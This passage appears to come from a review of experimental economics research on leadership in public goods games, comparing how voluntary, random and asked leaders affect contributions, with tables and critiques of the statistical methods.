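Arbak and Villeval argue that sorting explains why followers respond less to volunteers. An invented example with three people shows how this could work. Anna gives 12 tokens when she leads and 80 per cent of the leader's contribution when she follows. Ben and Carl each give 6 tokens when they lead and 20 per cent when they follow. Only Anna volunteers, and followers respond the same way however the leader was chosen.

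| | Leader gives | Average follower gives | Followers' share of leader's contribution | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna volunteers | 12 | 2.4 | 0.20 | 16.8 |
| Lot falls on Anna | 12 | 2.4 | 0.20 | 16.8 |
| Lot falls on Ben or Carl | 6 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 12.0 |
| Average over all draws | 8 | 2.8 | 0.35 | 13.6 |

When Anna volunteers, the group contributes more in total, but her followers are the two least responsive members. If the leader is drawn at random instead, Anna is a follower two times out of three. She then gives 4.8 tokens in response to a contribution of 6, and the other follower gives 1.2. Followers of imposed leaders therefore look more responsive than followers of volunteers.

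Sorting was weaker in the actual experiment because volunteers who lost the draw remained among the followers. They made up 17 per cent of followers in groups with a voluntary leader. Drawing leaders at random from everyone would raise the share of followers willing to volunteer in that period to about 26 per cent. Rejected volunteers gave about 5.7 tokens more than other followers in groups with a leader, so the larger share would increase the average follower's contribution by about half a token.

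That is close to the difference to be explained. At a response of 0.39 per token, volunteers' followers would have given 4.7 tokens rather than 5.5 if the volunteers had given only as much as imposed leaders did. Followers of imposed leaders gave 5.0, or about 0.4 more. The difference is about 1.1 tokens if only periods 11 to 20 are used for the volunteers. Sorting could account for all of the smaller difference and nearly half of the larger one. This calculation assumes that rejected volunteers would have been just as generous if they had never been asked whether they wanted to lead.

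The imposed block provides more evidence, because the same 51 players could also volunteer in the blocks before and after it. As followers of imposed leaders, those who volunteered often gave 7.3 tokens and those who rarely did gave 3.0. Followers of volunteers in the basic game gave 8.0 and 3.0, respectively, but their leaders had contributed somewhat more. Followers who volunteered about equally often therefore gave similar amounts under both kinds of leader, as the sorting explanation predicts. But how often someone volunteers is an imperfect measure of cooperativeness, because it also depends on what they expect from others and on their experience in earlier periods.

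In a direct test, every player would say in every period whether they wanted to lead. The computer would then decide at random whether to draw the leader from the volunteers or from the whole group, and would tell the followers which. The experimenter could compare how followers who had not volunteered responded to the same contribution under the two rules. Because both sets of followers had declined to lead, any difference would be due to the volunteering signal. Comparing all the followers instead would add the sorting effect back in, and the difference between the two comparisons would measure its size.

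## Préget, Nguyen-Van and Willinger: which kinds of contributor volunteer

To find out who volunteers, Préget and colleagues had 40 students in Montpellier complete a task that sorted them into contributor types, then play a game in which they could volunteer to lead.

### Sorting players into types

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr devised the task for their 2001 experiment on conditional cooperation. Groups of four play a public goods game once. Each player has 20 tokens, and the marginal return in Montpellier is 0.5. Each player chooses an unconditional contribution, made without knowing what the others will give. They also fill in a schedule of 21 entries, stating how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20.

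The computer then draws one member of each group. The other three give their unconditional contributions, and the drawn member gives the amount his or her schedule lists for the average of those three contributions. Players don't know in advance whom the computer will draw, so they have reason to take both decisions seriously.

A player who cares only about money should enter zero 21 times, and Préget and colleagues classed players who did so as free riders. Conditional cooperators entered larger amounts as the others' average rose, with a positive rank correlation significant at the 1 per cent level. Triangle contributors gave more as the average rose to about 10 tokens, then less as it rose further. The category "other" covers everyone else, including people who would give the same positive amount whatever the others did. These invented schedules show one example of each.

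| Average given by the other three | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator gives | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Free rider gives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triangle contributor gives | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Other (a steady giver) gives | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The conditional cooperator in the table gives a little less than the others do, which is typical of the type.

The nine free riders made unconditional contributions averaging 4.7 tokens, so they were less selfish than their schedules suggest. They may have hoped to influence the member whose schedule would count, but they would have lost tokens by doing so. One extra token raises the average that this member sees by only a third of a token. Even a member who matched the average exactly would add just that third, and the giver would get back about 0.67 tokens for the one given. Some of the free riders must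 have misjudged this or cared somewhat about the others.

### Who went first

The main game lasted 20 rounds, with the same payoffs and groups throughout. Each round began with a 60-second countdown. As in Rivas and Sutter's volunteer groups, the first member to contribute before it ran out became the leader. Everyone saw all four contributions at the end of the round.

Préget and colleagues' 2012 working paper lists who led each group in every round, so readers can follow each type over time. The table gives the percentage of rounds that the average player of each type led.

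| | Players | Unconditional contribution | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 | Rounds 11–15 | Rounds 16–20 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 15 | 13.4 | 36 | 35 | 33 | 25 | 32 |
| Free rider | 9 | 4.7 | 13 | 13 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Triangle contributor | 6 | 9.0 | 17 | 30 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Other | 10 | 9.7 | 24 | 16 | 14 | 32 | 22 |

If type made no difference, each type would have led at a rate of about 24 per cent. In the first round, conditional cooperators led six of the ten groups and free riders led none. Conditional cooperators kept up their rate until the last five rounds, when players in the "other" category overtook them. Six of the nine vacancies also occurred in those five rounds.

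These rates show only who moved first, so they count members who were willing to lead but slower as followers. Préget and colleagues checked whether some types were faster than others and found no relation between type and speed. Conditional cooperators may also have kept each other from leading, since four of the ten groups had more than one. In the six groups with only one, that player led 38 per cent of the time.

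The working paper claims only that conditional cooperators led more often than free riders. The 2016 article extends the claim to the other two types, on weaker evidence. Its simplest test counts every round as a separate observation, although the same 40 people supplied all of them. If each player counts once, conditional cooperators led on average just over three rounds more than free riders, with a standard error of about 1.3. The difference between conditional cooperators and the "other" category is only about two rounds, with a similar standard error, and could be due to chance. The article also reports a probit regression in which conditional cooperators differ significantly from all three types, but it fits more than 20 coefficients to data from 40 people.

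In that regression, a conditional cooperator was 24 percentage points more likely than a free rider to lead in a given round (standard error 9.5). Players who had led in the first round were 34 points more likely to lead later. Those who had led in the previous round were 9 points less likely to lead, so members took turns to some extent. Eldest siblings were 19 points more likely to lead than others, and graduate students were 22 points less likely than undergraduates. Women and men did not differ significantly in how likely they were to lead. Type explains only part of the variation, since conditional cooperators led anywhere from one to 13 rounds.

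Conditional cooperators were 37 per cent of the players in rounds with a leader, but they led 51 per cent of those rounds. This reduced their share of the followers to 33 per cent, whereas choosing leaders by lottery would on average have left it at 37 per cent. This sorting therefore made the followers only slightly less cooperative.

### How much each type gave as leader

Leaders gave 12.8 tokens on average and followers 7.2. According to the working paper, among leaders, those in the "other" category gave the most and free riders the least, with conditional cooperators in between. Free riders who led still gave slightly more on average than conditional cooperators who followed.

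The article's regression confirms that leaders in the "other" category gave more than free riders, by 8.1 tokens (standard error 3.6). The model is censored, like Arbak and Villeval's Tobit, so the difference in tokens actually given was smaller. Conditional cooperators gave 1.2 tokens less than free riders (standard error 3.9) after controls for gender, education and other characteristics. This estimate is too imprecise to support Préget and colleagues' conclusion that free riders and conditional cooperators gave similar amounts when they led, since conditional cooperators could have given almost nine tokens less or more than six tokens more.

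In the same model, leaders' contributions fell by about half a token per round. The model includes only a single trend for all leaders, so it cannot show whether some types' contributions fell faster than others'. Followers' contributions fell more sharply than leaders'.

### Why a conditional cooperator would go first

Préget and colleagues argue that conditional cooperators have a good reason to wait, since a follower can see the leader's contribution before deciding. Waiting also paid more. At the average contributions, a follower earned about 30.0 tokens per round and a leader about 24.4, while players in rounds without a leader earned about 21.4. Leading therefore paid more than having no leader, but a leader emerged in 191 of the 200 rounds, so a player who held back could usually count on someone else to lead. This may be why free riders led so rarely, although conditional cooperators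 led twice as often as free riders despite having the same financial reason to hold back.

The article gives two reasons. First, conditional cooperators are probably more optimistic about other people. Gächter, Nosenzo, Renner and Sefton had found that cooperative players expect more cooperation from others, perhaps because people tend to assume that others resemble them. Second, conditional cooperators are more generous than the other types even when they have nothing to respond to. Their unconditional contributions averaged 13.4 tokens, which was significantly higher.

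Among players of the same type, each additional token of unconditional contribution lowered the chance of leading by 1.3 percentage points, although this is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Préget and colleagues suggest that the sign may be misleading, because unconditional contributions and types are so closely related that the regression cannot easily separate their effects. Even so, the result does not support the idea that general generosity led people to volunteer, and it contradicts the working paper's prediction that the players who intended to give most would move first.

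Optimism is harder to test because Préget and colleagues didn't ask players what they expected from their followers. If optimism mattered, players whose group members had given generously in the previous round should have been more willing to lead in the next. They added the others' previous contributions to the regression and found no significant effect. Conditional cooperators also kept leading at nearly the same rate for 15 rounds while followers' contributions fell. Perhaps their optimism was slow to change, or they led because they expected others to contribute even less without a leader.

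The two reasons also overlap. A conditional cooperator who gives 13 tokens without seeing anyone else's contribution presumably expects the others to give a similar amount. A large unconditional contribution may therefore reflect optimism as much as generosity.

Players may also have led strategically, giving a lot early on to encourage contributions from which they could profit later. Préget and colleagues doubt this because the chance of leading did not fall significantly over the game. But a strategic player could keep going first towards the end, since it costs nothing to go first and contribute nothing. Individual leaders' contributions in the last few rounds would be better evidence. The free riders' timing does little to support a strategic account, though, because they led most often in rounds 11 to 15, when much of the benefit from encouraging others had gone.

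The puzzle may also come from overstating what a conditional cooperator gains by waiting. A follower sees only one of the other three contributions before deciding, whereas a leader can influence all three. In fixed groups, a leader also knows what everyone gave in earlier rounds and can give less next time if the others do not respond, so going first risks only one round's contribution. In groups that change every round, a conditional cooperator would have less information and might be more inclined to wait.

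### Taking the initiative without an offered role

In the Montpellier experiment, players could volunteer to go first during a countdown. Bruttel and Fischbacher (2010), in *Taking the initiative. What motivates leaders?*, studied a game that doesn't offer this role, so players have to realize for themselves that setting an example might help.

They divided 96 students in Konstanz into 12 groups of eight. In each of 30 rounds, the computer randomly paired the members of each group, and both players in a pair chose a number from 2 to 100. Whoever chose the lower number earned that many points, and the other earned nothing. If the numbers were equal, they shared the points. Everyone in the group then saw all eight numbers. Players tried to undercut one another, so numbers and earnings usually fell until somebody suddenly chose a very high number and others followed.

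Bruttel and Fischbacher call such players leaders, but "initiator" is a clearer name because everyone in this game chooses simultaneously. A player qualified by choosing 100 in the first round. In rounds 2 to 28, a player qualified by raising their number by more than 30 points, to above the group's highest number from the previous round. There were 39 initiators, 16 of whom were the first in their group.

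The first initiators earned 524 points on average, later initiators 576 and the remaining players 643. At 30 points to the euro, the first initiators earned about four euros less than players who never took the initiative. They were also more willing than the others to give up money for someone else. In three earlier choices, each player could take 2 units and give a partner 2, or take 1 and give the partner 4, 5 or 6. On average, the first initiators chose the larger total in nearly two of the three choices, while later initiators and the other players did so in less than one.

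Bruttel and Fischbacher also asked participants for their expectations, which the Montpellier experiment did not do. Initiators predicted the response to their high number quite accurately and, if anything, underestimated the group's next average by about 4 points, so excessive optimism does not explain why they acted. They did underestimate the chance that someone else would initiate in the same round, so some may have acted because they thought nobody else would. This explanation fits a game in which earnings fall for several rounds before anyone reacts. It is less convincing for Montpellier, where leaders rarely waited long enough to see whether someone else would go first.

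Initiators scored higher on a three-question test of whether people reconsider an intuitive but wrong answer, which suggests that seeing the opportunity also took some thought. The difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Men made up 75 per cent of the first initiators and 37 per cent of players who never took the initiative, but gender was no longer significant after controlling for the test score. Initiators and other players took similar risks in a lottery task.

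For 10 points, players could display their seat number next to their chosen number. Initiators did this in 16 per cent of the rounds in which they raised the number, while players who never took the initiative did it less than 1 per cent of the time. Bruttel and Fischbacher read this as a desire for attention, but acknowledge that displaying the seat number could also have made the example more noticeable. The abstract of the published version, *Taking the initiative* (Bruttel and Fischbacher, 2013), no longer lists attention among the main determinants. The published version adds that initiators were more patient and believed more strongly that they controlled what happened to them, though the working paper had found no link with that belief. The evidence on personality is therefore less stable than the finding that initiators cared about the total everyone earned.

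### Giving more as leader and wanting to lead

Generous people may volunteer to lead, but leading may also make people more generous. The gap between 12.8 and 7.2 tokens in Montpellier combines both effects. *Altruistic or Expected Leadership?* (Fernández-Duque and Hiscox, 2022) separates these effects by asking people what they would give with and without influence, and then which situation they would prefer.

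They recruited 394 first movers, 93 through a laboratory at Harvard and 301 at three universities in Mexico City. Each first mover divided money between themselves and a Save the Children fund for East Africa, and an anonymous partner made the same kind of decision. The first mover chose one donation to apply if the partner would see it before deciding and another to apply if the partner would see it only afterwards. The partner saw the donation in both cases, so a desire to look good could not easily explain a difference between the two donations. The first mover then chose which case would have a two-thirds chance of taking effect.

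First movers donated an average of 60 per cent of their endowment when they could influence their partner and 56 per cent when they could not. Seventy per cent gave the same amount in both cases, 22 per cent gave more when they had influence, and 8 per cent gave less. Fernández-Duque and Hiscox call giving more with influence "contributing extra", and use "seeking primacy" for people who give the same amount in both cases but choose to make influence more likely.

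The 88 first movers who contributed extra were not especially keen to have influence, and 58 per cent of them made the case without influence more likely. Among those who gave the same in both cases, 61 per cent tried to go first. The share was 71 per cent among those who gave more than the median and 52 per cent among the rest. The people most eager to go first were thus those who gave generously whether or not anyone could follow them.

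People who contributed extra and then chose less influence look reluctant, as if they felt obliged to set an example but would rather not have. Fernández-Duque and Hiscox found that beliefs partly explain this. First movers were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to contribute extra and then avoid influence if they expected that seeing their ordinary donation in advance would make the partner give less. Someone with this belief could avoid influence to raise more money for the charity. The reluctance was also more common in the American sample (80 per cent) than in the Mexican one (52 per cent), but only 20 Americans had contributed extra.

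Among people who gave the same in both cases, those who expected their example to raise the partner's donation were also 23 percentage points more likely to seek primacy. With a full set of controls, the difference fell to 14 points and was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. Those whose donation met what they thought others expected were not significantly more or less likely to seek primacy. Participants earned nothing from a partner's donation, so those who sought influence to raise it had no financial motive.

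This gives some support to the view that conditional cooperators volunteer because they expect a response, but those expectations may be wrong. First movers predicted that partners would give about 51 cents more for each extra dollar they saw the first mover give, but partners who decided without an audience showed no measurable response. In Mexico, 267 of 317 partners gave everything they had, which left little room for a response.

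The steady high donors in this experiment resemble the unconditional givers whom Préget and colleagues placed in the "other" category, but players in that category led less often than conditional cooperators. The category is mixed and includes only ten people, so this is not a clear contradiction. The risks also differ, because followers can take advantage of a leader in a public goods game, whereas a donor to charity gives away the same amount whatever the partner does.

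Only 37 of the 394 first movers both contributed extra and chose to make influence more likely. Another 51 contributed extra but preferred not to have influence. If an experimenter imposed the role of leader, people like these 51 would contribute extra, even though they might never volunteer to lead.

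## Four ways of selecting a leader compared

In most of the experiments described so far, any group member could volunteer to lead. An experimenter can also pick one member at random and ask whether they will lead. If that member declines, the group has no leader, even if someone else was willing.

This rule can pass over a willing leader, but it makes the results easier to interpret. The other members never get to choose, so the followers of someone who accepts are as cooperative, on average, as the followers of an imposed leader. The sorting effect therefore can't hide any signal that volunteering sends to followers.

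### Asking one member to lead

Haigner and Wakolbinger used a rule of this kind in *To lead or not to lead*, where only 5 of the 18 members who had the choice decided to go first. In other groups, they imposed the role on a random member. Groups with voluntary leaders did better than groups with involuntary ones. According to Xu, Zhang and Zheng, this was true whether the leader contributed before or after the others. If so, part of the advantage did not come from setting an example. Being free to choose may itself have helped, as Rivas and Sutter suggested about their own volunteer groups.

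The low acceptance rate does not necessarily mean that people dislike leading, because declining meant contributing last, which should appeal to a conditional cooperator. The estimate is also rough, since with only 18 people the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 53 per cent.

In Dannenberg's (2015) *Leading by example versus leading by words in voluntary contribution experiments*, players could lead by contributing first or by making a non-binding pledge before everyone contributed simultaneously. Few chose to contribute first, and most preferred to make a pledge or not to lead at all. Xu, Zhang and Zheng think so few chose to go first because the choice bound them for all periods. The pledge is another likely reason, since it offered some influence without having to contribute first.

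With so few volunteers, there would have been hardly any groups to study. Dannenberg therefore sometimes overrode the first mover's choice, without telling participants how likely this was. Overriding choices put some people into the role who would not have chosen it, which helps separate the effect of the role from the effect of the kind of person who wants it. Both mattered, since players gave more when they had to lead by example, and those who chose to do so were particularly cooperative. Leading by example raised contributions whether or not the leader had chosen it, while pledges had only small effects.

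### Four rules in one experiment

These experiments offered the choice to only one member, so they cannot show whether asking everyone would have been better. Xu, Zhang and Zheng tested both approaches with 160 students at Tsinghua University, who took part online between April and July 2020. The payoffs matched those of the four-player game in the first section, with 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.4. Students played ten periods in groups of four, which the computer redrew every period. One arrangement had no leaders and served as a control, and the other four used the rules below.

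| Rule | Who leads | Number of leaders | What a vacancy means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader by lot | A random member, who cannot refuse | 1 | Cannot occur |
| All volunteers lead | Everyone who volunteers | 0 to 4 | All four members declined |
| One volunteer by lot | A random member of those who volunteer | 0 or 1 | All four members declined |
| One member asked | A random member, who may decline | 0 or 1 | One member declined |

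Arbak and Villeval had selected the leader by drawing lots among the volunteers. Here, the leader did not know how many others had volunteered. When all volunteers led, they learned how many leaders there were before contributing simultaneously. The followers then saw all of their contributions.

The researchers expected the group to do best when only one member was asked to lead. A member who accepts has shown a willingness to lead and has no other leader to rely on, while a refusal doesn't show whether the other three members are willing. The researchers expected the worst results when all volunteers led, because leaders could free ride on one another and having no leader would show that nobody was willing.

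| | No leadership | Leader by lot | All volunteers lead | One volunteer by lot | One member asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 6.1 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| Groups with a leader (%) | – | 100 | 56 | 75 | 49 |
| Average with a leader | – | 7.8 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 11.0 |
| Average without a leader | 6.1 | – | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Leader gives | – | 11.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 16.2 |
| Each follower gives | – | 6.7 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
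| Leaders giving 5 tokens or fewer (%) | – | 31 | 50 | 28 | 8 |

When everyone who volunteered became a leader, players gave 3.3 tokens less than in the control arrangement and 5.1 less than with a leader chosen by lot. Contributions under the other three rules did not differ significantly from the control in rank-sum tests, which compare the ranks of observations from two arrangements rather than their averages.

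Xu, Zhang and Zheng's conclusion that introducing leadership does not raise contributions is too strong for leaders chosen by lot. Groups with such leaders gave 1.8 tokens more than the control groups, and the article's 95 per cent interval for the difference is 0.3 to 3.2, although the rank-sum test gives a p-value of 0.098. The gain is 9 per cent of the endowment, not far below the 11 to 12.7 percentage points that Eisenkopf and Kölpin found for imposed leaders in fixed groups.

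### Vacancies

When all volunteers could lead, 44 per cent of groups had no leader. These groups account for about two-thirds of the 3.3-token shortfall against the control. The rest comes from groups with a leader, which also gave less than the control groups.

The article puts contributions in groups without a leader at about 54 per cent of those in groups with one. Reproducing that figure requires including the control groups and the groups whose leader was chosen by lot. Under the three voluntary rules, groups without a leader gave about a third as much as groups with one.

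Because the computer formed groups at random, we can put an upper limit on how much of the shortfall in groups without a leader comes from a lack of generous members rather than from discouragement. When all volunteers led, players volunteered 17.5 per cent of the time. If these volunteers would have given all 20 tokens in the control game, the remaining players would have needed to give 3.1 tokens each to bring the average up to the control groups' 6.1. In groups without a leader, they actually gave 1.1.

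Even on this extreme assumption, 2 of the 4.9 missing tokens remain unexplained. If the volunteers would have given only the 8.2 tokens they gave as leaders, the others would have needed to average 5.6, and a lack of generous members would explain very little. The calculation assumes that the students in the two arrangements were equally cooperative to begin with.

Some of the discouragement may have built up over several periods, as it seems to have in Arbak and Villeval's experiment. Contributions in groups without a leader fell over time under all three voluntary rules.

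One member's refusal lowered contributions less. If that member gave nothing and the other three gave as much as control players, the group would average about 4.5 tokens. The actual average was 3.8, so that member could account for most of the shortfall against the control, and the rest is small enough to be due to chance. This is consistent with the researchers' prediction that players would remain hopeful about members who had never been asked.

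In *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity*, Yu and Kocher (2020) found that periods without a leader also offset the benefits of voluntary leadership in fixed groups. Their 236 participants in Munich played ten periods in groups of four. Two members of each group had a marginal return of 0.4 and the other two had 0.8, so contributing cost the second pair much less. In the voluntary arrangement, the computer drew one leader from those who volunteered.

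Groups with a volunteer gave an average of 9.7 tokens per player, compared with 7.2 in the control groups. When nobody volunteered, which happened in 26 per cent of periods, the average was 4.6. This pulled the overall average down to 8.4, which was not significantly different from the control. Groups with imposed leaders gave about as much overall, averaging 8.2 tokens when the leader had the low return and 9.2 when the leader had the high one.

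Vacancies became more common towards the end, when contributions were falling anyway. Yu and Kocher also used a separate task after the game to measure how much players cared about others. In their regression, groups without a volunteer are 2.7 tokens below the control before adjusting for the period, members' returns and their scores on this task. After adjusting, they are 1.7 tokens below (standard error 0.94), which is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Timing and members' preferences therefore seem to explain part of the apparent damage from a vacancy.

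### When several people lead

Half of the leaders gave 5 tokens or fewer when all volunteers could lead. Xu, Zhang and Zheng attribute this to free riding among leaders, each of whom can hope that another will set the example. They suggest that the same hope discouraged people from volunteering. Players volunteered 17.5 per cent of the time under this rule and 25.6 per cent when the computer drew only one volunteer to lead.

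Leading is also less profitable when there are several leaders. For a leader to recoup an extra token contributed, each follower must add 0.5 tokens if there is one leader, 0.75 if there are two leaders and two followers, and 1.5 if there are three leaders and one follower.

But at most 11 of the 45 groups with any leader had more than one, because those 45 groups had only 56 leaders in total. Even if the groups with several leaders gave nothing, the groups with a single leader averaged at most 5.3 tokens, compared with 7.5 tokens when the computer drew one leader from the volunteers. Free riding among leaders therefore cannot fully explain why contributions were so low when all volunteers led.

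What everyone learned before contributing may better explain the groups with one leader. If all volunteers lead and there is only one leader, that leader knows that the other three members declined, and so has good reason to give less. The followers also know this about one another. But when the computer draws one volunteer, the leader may have been one of several, so the members can still hope that others in the group are cooperative.

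The two rules also left different players as followers. When all volunteers led, every follower had declined to lead. When the computer drew one volunteer, 22 of the 180 followers in groups with a leader had wanted to lead. These 22 gave 11.1 tokens on average, and the other followers gave about 5.0. (The article's figure of 3.9 for players who did not volunteer also includes groups without a leader.) Followers gave 3.7 tokens less when all volunteers led, but excluding the volunteers who were not drawn lowers the average under the random draw by only about 0.8. The difference in who followed therefore explains about a fifth of the gap. Much of the rest could be a response to the leaders, who gave 4.5 tokens less when all volunteers led.

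Xu, Zhang and Zheng also report that followers responded most to the least generous leader. Followers' contributions correlated at 0.42 with the lowest leader contribution and at 0.28 with the highest. If followers do respond to the lowest contribution, a leader gains nothing by giving more than the least generous leader does.

The evidence for this is thin, however. The published p-values match a sample of about 44 groups, so the calculation appears to include groups with one leader, where the lowest and highest contributions are the same. If so, the difference between the two correlations depends on at most 11 groups.

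### Why the members who accepted gave so much

The 39 members who accepted when asked gave 16.2 tokens on average, and only three of them gave 5 or fewer. Xu, Zhang and Zheng describe this rule as a higher barrier to leadership, since most members never get the chance to volunteer. But those who were asked accepted 49 per cent of the time, far more often than players volunteered under the other two rules. The rules with fewer volunteers produced less generous leaders, the opposite of what we would expect if only generosity determined who volunteered.

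The role itself may have encouraged generosity. A member who is asked to lead knows the group will have no leader if they decline, whereas a volunteer under the other rules can leave the job to someone else. This would fit Dannenberg's finding that having to lead by example makes people give more. The difference may also be due to the particular students who took part, since each arrangement had only 32.

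Candidates who agreed to lead made their groups much better off but probably gave up a little money themselves. At the average contributions, a leader who accepted earned 21.4 tokens and each follower earned 28.4, while members of groups whose chosen candidate declined earned 22.3 on average. We do not know, however, what the groups with leaders would have done if their candidate had declined.

These groups also help test whether volunteering acts as a signal, because their followers could not sort themselves. Leaders who accepted gave 5.0 tokens more than leaders chosen by lot, and their followers gave 2.6 tokens more, or about 0.5 tokens for each extra token from the leader. Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimated about 0.7 for imposed leaders, so the leaders' larger contributions are enough to explain the followers' generosity. There is no sign that followers gave more because the leader had chosen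 the role, though averages could hide a signal if followers responded differently at high and low contributions.

The correlations in the article provide little evidence about this. Across the ten periods, the correlation between leader and follower contributions was 0.61 when all volunteers led, 0.57 when the computer drew one volunteer, 0.55 when one member was asked and close to zero when the leader was chosen by lot. The p-values are consistent with ten observations, so the correlations are apparently between the averages for each period. If so, they measure whether leaders and followers gave more in the same periods, not whether followers matched their own leader. None is significant at the 5 per cent level, and the article treats 0.57 but not 0.55 as evidence of a clear relationship, although the two hardly differ.

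### How much the statistical tests can show

Each arrangement had two sessions of 16 students, and each session was divided into four new groups every period. The rank-sum tests treat the resulting 80 groups over ten periods as independent observations. But the same 32 students formed all 80 groups, and those in the same session could influence one another. A student who meets three free riders in one period may give less in the next, which may then discourage a new set of partners. The tests do not allow for this dependence, so their p-values are too small.

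Rematching generates fewer independent observations than keeping groups together, although Xu, Zhang and Zheng write that it generates more. In fixed groups, 32 students would have provided eight groups that never affected one another, but because they were rematched within two sessions, they provide only two independent observations. Yu and Kocher avoid this problem by keeping groups fixed and counting each one as a single independent observation in their rank-sum tests.

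Counting each session once leaves only two observations per arrangement. Even if both sessions of one arrangement had lower averages than both sessions of another, the two-sided p-value would be one in three. Comparing the two sessions in which all volunteers led with the other eight would be more informative. If all the arrangements worked equally well, the chance that those two sessions would have the two lowest averages would be one in 45.

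The data and code for *How to Select the Leader in a One-Shot Public Goods Game* are public, so anyone can run this comparison. No referee mentions the dependence between groups in the published reports, and one calls the rank-sum tests appropriate.

The poor result when all volunteers led would still be significant at the 5 per cent level if the 80 groups in each arrangement contained only as much information as ten independent groups with the same spread. This holds for both the 3.3-token difference from the control and the 5.1-token difference from a leader chosen by lot. Smaller differences would no longer be significant, such as the 1.8-token gap between a leader chosen by lot and one volunteer chosen by lot, for which the article reports a p-value of 0.03. This calculation is only a rough guide, and it cannot rule out that two sessions went badly for reasons unrelated to the rule.

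The "effect sizes" in the appendix are differences in tokens, not the standardised measures the term usually refers to. The appendix also gives two very different intervals for the same comparison between no leadership and a leader chosen by lot, one from −3.2 to −0.3 tokens and the other from −9.4 to 5.9. The averages and standard deviations in the article support the narrower interval.

### Rematching, several leaders or the way people volunteer

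Rivas and Sutter found a large advantage for volunteers, whereas Xu, Zhang and Zheng found none in overall contributions. The table compares the main results as a percentage of each player's endowment. A positive number means groups under the voluntary rule gave more than groups with imposed leaders. The last column leaves out periods in which nobody led.

| Experiment and rule | Groups | Periods without a leader (%) | Difference, all periods | Difference, periods with a leader |
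|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivas and Sutter, first to contribute leads | Fixed | 3 | +28 | About the same |
| Yu and Kocher, one volunteer by lot | Fixed | 26 | −1 | +5 |
| Arbak and Villeval, one volunteer by lot | Rematched | 44 | −7 | +5 |
| Xu, Zhang and Zheng, one volunteer by lot | Rematched | 25 | −9 | −2 |
| Xu, Zhang and Zheng, one member asked | Rematched | 51 | −2 | +16 |
| Xu, Zhang and Zheng, all volunteers lead | Rematched | 44 | −26 | −19 |

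For Yu and Kocher, the comparison uses the average of their two arrangements with imposed leaders. The last column can make volunteer leaders look more effective than they were, because groups were more likely to have a leader in early periods, when contributions were higher.

Allowing several leaders may help explain the very poor result in the last row. It cannot explain why results also differ among the other voluntary rules in the table, which allowed only one leader at a time and ranged from 28 points above imposed leaders to 9 points below.

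*Promoting cooperation by leading* (He and Zheng, 2024) tests the effect of rematching more directly by comparing the four selection rules in fixed groups. According to Xu, Zhang and Zheng, asking one member worked better in these groups than each of the other rules, including choosing a leader by lot. In rematched groups, asking one member was significantly better only than letting all volunteers lead. Letting all volunteers lead was therefore worse than asking one member whether or not groups were rematched, but a voluntary rule outperformed imposed leaders only when groups stayed together.

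This suggests that fixed groups help volunteers, perhaps because volunteers can build a reputation in them. However, Yu and Kocher also used fixed groups and found almost no overall advantage. Their players had different returns from the shared account, which may have made it harder to agree on a fair contribution, so the results are not directly comparable.

How players volunteer probably also affects how often a group has no leader. With a 60-second countdown, only 3 per cent of periods had no leader in Rivas and Sutter's experiment, and 4.5 per cent in that of Préget and colleagues. Yu and Kocher's groups also stayed together, but their players decided simultaneously whether to volunteer, and 26 per cent of periods had no leader. During a countdown, a player who sees that nobody has contributed yet can still step in, whereas players who decide simultaneously may all hold back because they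 expect someone else to volunteer.

Eliminating vacancies would not by itself reproduce Rivas and Sutter's result. In periods that had a leader, volunteers were only about 5 points ahead of imposed leaders in the experiments by Yu and Kocher and by Arbak and Villeval, compared with 28 points in Jena. Rivas and Sutter's imposed groups did badly, which probably explains some of the remaining difference. In Xu, Zhang and Zheng's experiment, by contrast, groups with a leader chosen by lot had the highest average of all, so volunteers had a much higher average to beat.

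## Public goods games in which moving first lets a player give less

In the linear games described so far, a selfish player gains nothing by going first with a small contribution, because selfish followers give nothing whatever the leader does. But if someone in the group values the public good enough to pay for part of it alone, whoever goes first can give little and leave the cost to that person. The economist Hal Varian made this argument in 1994.

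### How a low first gift shifts the cost

Suppose two players each have wealth w. A player who gives g ends up with

w − g + a ln(G),

where G is the sum of both gifts and a measures how much that player values the public good. One player, the high-value player, has an a of 10, and the low-value player has an a of 8.

An extra unit costs its giver 1 and brings them a benefit of a/G, which shrinks as the total grows. The high-value player therefore wants the total to reach 10, and the low-value player wants it to reach 8. A selfish player doesn't care who provides the money, so each gives just enough to bring the total up to their own target, or nothing if the other has already given enough. Below that target, each unit one player gives reduces the other's gift by one unit.

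If they choose at the same time, the high-value player gives 10 and the low-value player gives nothing. The high-value player ends with w + 13.0 and the low-value player with w + 18.4.

If the high-value player goes first and gives nothing, the low-value player's best reply is to give 8. The high-value player's payoff rises to w + 20.8, while the low-value player's falls to w + 8.6. Their combined payoff is 2.0 lower than when they moved at the same time.

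If the high-value player moved first and gave a small amount, such as 3, the low-value player would give 5 and the total would still be 8. The high-value player would have given 3 without raising the total.

If the low-value player goes first in this example, that player gives nothing and the high-value player then gives 10, as when they moved together. Committing to nothing benefits the high-value player only if the other player values the good enough. When the high-value player's a is 10, the other's must be above about 3.7. Otherwise, the high-value player does better by providing the 10 units alone.

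A fundraiser who has to ask donors one after another should therefore not start with the person who would give the most if no one else gave. Some evidence from real fundraising conflicts with this. In a field experiment by List and Lucking-Reiley, raising the initial contribution from 10 to 67 per cent of the campaign's goal increased later donations nearly sixfold.

### What happened when the experimenters set the order

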